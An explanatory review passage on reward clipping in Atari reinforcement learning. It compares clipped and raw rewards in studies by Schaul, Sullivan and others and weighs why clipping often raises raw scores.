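In 2021, Schaul and colleagues compared clipping with three ways of rescaling raw rewards: Pop-Art, their own scaling method, and a transformation that compresses large values. Clipping gave the best overall performance with their R2D2-based agent, which they trained for a billion frames per game.

The advantage was clearest in the mean human-normalised score, which a few games can dominate. Most of the results come from a single training run per game, so a difference in any one game could be luck. The comparison appears as learning curves, without printed totals.

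Even so, the result is informative because this agent, which used Adam, had not benefited meaningfully from Schaul and colleagues' scaling method. If clipping helped only by controlling the size of updates, it should have made little difference too. The clipped agent's lead suggests that clipping helped for some other reason, although repeated runs would make the case stronger.

### An agent that chooses between clipped and raw rewards

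Schaul and colleagues also built an agent that could use whichever kind of reward worked better. Its network had ten heads, or separate sets of outputs, each with its own action values. Five heads learned from raw rewards and five from clipped ones. The heads in each group had discount factors of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1, so one counted only the immediate reward and another weighted all rewards until the end of the game equally.

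All ten heads learned from all the agent's experience, but only one controlled the agent in each episode. A bandit algorithm chose that head, favouring those that seemed likely to score the most points based on the agent's past scores under each. It used undiscounted raw scores, even for heads that had learned from clipped rewards. In the final evaluation, the agent also used the head with the best raw score.

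The ten-head agent did much better than the single-head raw-reward agents, but only with Schaul and colleagues' scaling method. Without it, losses typically differed about a hundredfold between discount factors and even more between clipped and raw rewards. The raw-reward heads with long horizons then dominated the shared part of the network, and the agent did about as well as it would have with a single head.

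Schaul and colleagues think the option of pursuing clipped rewards explains "a good chunk" of the improvement, because the learning curves show clipping doing well on its own. But the ten-head agent could also choose among five horizons, which may have helped just as much. Training one version with only the five raw-reward heads and another with only the five clipped ones would show how much each option contributes.

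The design avoids some of the risk of ordinary clipping. A clipped head that ignores valuable targets can control the agent only while it earns more points than the alternatives. In Bowling, where clipping gives the same reward for any number of pins knocked down, the agent can switch to a raw-reward head.

### Score against number of rewards

Schaul and colleagues plotted training episodes of clipped and raw-reward agents in several games, with one dot per episode. The horizontal axis shows the number of non-zero rewards the agent received, and the vertical axis shows its raw score. As an agent learns, its dots should move to the right if it pursues clipped rewards and upwards if it pursues raw rewards.

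The plot lets readers check whether an agent is doing what its rewards encourage, which they can't tell from raw scores alone. In some games, the two agents differed as expected. But in Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, another maze game, the agent trained on clipped rewards could also get the higher raw score.

An agent that is worse at choosing valuable targets can still score higher because, in games without negative rewards, the score is the number of rewards multiplied by their average size. In an invented example, one agent collects 180 rewards averaging 30 points and scores 5,400, while another collects 300 averaging 20 points and scores 6,000.

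The Ms. Pac-Man result reverses the 2016 finding, in which Double DQN scored higher with Pop-Art than with clipping. The two findings are compatible because other clipped agents had already outscored that Pop-Art agent. The effect of clipping on a game's score can therefore depend on the agent as well as the game.

### PPO with and without clipping

Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, tested PPO, a popular actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. They trained it on all 57 games with both clipped and raw rewards, using three runs per game. Without clipping, the same settings had to work for games whose highest scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball.

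Their main question was whether PPO could cope with raw rewards if it borrowed five techniques from DreamerV3, an agent designed to learn many kinds of task with one group of settings. The most effective was to have the critic predict a compressed version of the return:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

A return of 10 becomes 2.4 and a return of 10,000 becomes 9.2. The agent converts the critic's predictions back into points before using them to update its policy, so compressing returns makes the critic's task easier without changing the agent's goal, whereas clipping changes both.

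With clipped rewards, PPO did about as well with all five techniques as without them. With raw rewards, PPO did far worse without the techniques. Adding them recovered most of the loss, but PPO still scored slightly lower than it did with clipping alone. Compression by itself greatly improved PPO's performance on raw rewards, and it was the only technique tested whose removal from the full set lowered the Atari scores.

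Sullivan and colleagues call clipping "a simple and strong baseline that is hard to beat". They published the scores as graphs, so the exact size of the remaining gap is hard to determine. They tried tuning the full set of techniques both by hand and automatically, but neither improved on the default settings, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for the gap.

### Why clipping can raise the raw score

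No agent could outscore one that maximised the raw score perfectly. So when a clipped agent scores higher than a raw-reward agent, either the raw-reward agent hasn't learned to maximise its rewards well, or discounting has made those rewards a poor guide to the final score, or both.

Researchers have tested scale more thoroughly than any other explanation. In the experiments by Hessel and colleagues in 2018 and by Sullivan and colleagues, agents trained on raw rewards did badly until the researchers controlled the size of the returns or of the critic's targets, which made up most or all of the difference. Scale matters for another reason in actor-critic agents, which usually receive a small bonus for keeping their choices varied, with a weight of 0.01 in the 2019 study. If raw rewards make the rest of the update thousands of times larger, the bonus stops mattering and the agent may settle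 on a strategy too early. But scale can't easily explain why clipping stayed ahead of Pop-Art in 2019, or why it helped Schaul and colleagues' agent.

Sullivan and colleagues point out that clipping makes rewards effectively denser by giving all non-zero rewards the same weight. With raw rewards, rare large ones can obscure the effect of frequent small ones. Suppose an agent eats about 150 pellets per game, at 10 points each, and has an even chance of also catching one 1,600-point ghost. Luck with the ghost gives the score a standard deviation of 800 points, while learning to eat ten more pellets adds only 100. Even if nothing else varied, the agent would need about 256 games for the improvement to reach twice the standard error of its average score. With clipped rewards, the ghost contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 and the ten pellets add 10, so one game is enough.

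Neither Sullivan and colleagues nor the other three studies tested this explanation separately from the rest. The closest test is in robotics. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) examined rewards that include a penalty for moving too fast, using a two-link pendulum called a Pendubot and a Franka robot arm. When the penalty had a low weight, the agents learned with or without a cap on it. At higher weights, agents failed without the cap, and adding it restored much of the performance, over five runs per setting. In single runs examined more closely, the uncapped rewards also produced much larger errors in the critic. The paper attributes the cap's benefit to reducing the influence of rare, very fast movements.

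That supports the idea that limiting extreme rewards can make learning easier. It doesn't show that treating all rewards as equal helps, because the cap applied to only one part of the reward, and not the main part.

A clipped agent has less reason to risk its life for a large reward. Van Hasselt and colleagues offered this kind of explanation for Time Pilot but did not test it. In 2019, Hessel and colleagues wrote that clipping might change exploration and willingness to take risks, among other things, but left both for future research. Their agents did not treat the loss of a life as the end of an episode, so the advantage they found for clipping doesn't depend on that rule.

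Van Hasselt and colleagues also linked the Time Pilot result to the short horizon produced by a discount factor of 0.99. If this were the main reason for clipping's success, its advantage should shrink as horizons grow. But clipping still had an advantage in Schaul and colleagues' agent, where a reward keeps half its weight at a delay of about 15 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds at a discount factor of 0.99. It also had an advantage in the 2019 study, where the agents adjusted their own discount factors. In some games, the version with Pop-Art extended its horizon to almost 1,000 decisions (a discount factor of about 0.999).

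These agents differ in too many ways for this to count as a controlled test, but it makes a short horizon unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Hessel and colleagues removed discounting altogether in 2019, their agent did very poorly overall, although it beat much stronger agents at Bowling. Separate scores for the ten heads in Schaul and colleagues' agent would help settle the question, because those heads cover every combination of five discount factors and two kinds of reward.

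Schaul and colleagues write that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games. Small rewards often mark progress towards larger ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating pellets clears the maze, and the next maze has four more energy pills and more chances to eat ghosts. So in many games, an agent that scores as often as possible will do most of what a good player does.

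By itself, this explains only why clipping lowers scores so little. Explaining why a clipped agent scores more also requires one of the other explanations, such as a denser signal that makes the simpler goal easier to learn. The plot for Ms. Pac-Man and Alien fits this combination, since the agent that pursued more rewards could also earn more points. Centipede, Bowling and Skiing show that counting rewards matches scoring points only in some games. The 28 control tasks from 2019 can't show how well the match holds elsewhere, because clipping would not have changed their rewards.

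The evidence so far suggests that clipping beats untreated raw rewards mainly because it limits their scale. Its advantage over well-scaled raw rewards is smaller and less certain, and the experiments don't yet show which of the other explanations accounts for it.

### Clipping in recent research

Clipping remains common in Atari research. In 2025, Castro discussed it alongside other features of DQN's set-up that affect what Atari experiments measure. One of these is the random delay of up to 30 idle actions at the start of a game, which most implementations still use.

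Researchers usually train agents on clipped rewards and evaluate them on raw scores, as two papers from 2026 show. *ANO* (2026), which proposes a new way to update an agent's policy, reduces each training reward to its sign and records raw scores for evaluation. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) adds a bonus to PPO's rewards for actions that were common in the agent's best episodes. It clips the game's rewards to −1, 0 or +1 during training and reports raw scores on 49 games, with a median human-normalised score of 148.4%.

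Using the same clipping for every method makes comparisons between them fairer. But as with DQN, an agent's raw score in a game still depends partly on how closely the clipped return matches the game's own scoring.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still warns that clipping changes the agent's goal and can produce behaviour that makes sense under the clipped rewards but is poor under the true ones. In economics, where rewards may be sums of money, that would mean preferring two small profits to one large one.

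In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) includes clipping among the techniques that made DQN stable and considers it acceptable in many Atari experiments. But Bista warns that clipping rewards without understanding the task's purpose can hide important trade-offs in healthcare, drone control or communication network management. For example, a drone that provides wireless coverage might receive the same +1 for reconnecting one phone as for reconnecting a hospital.
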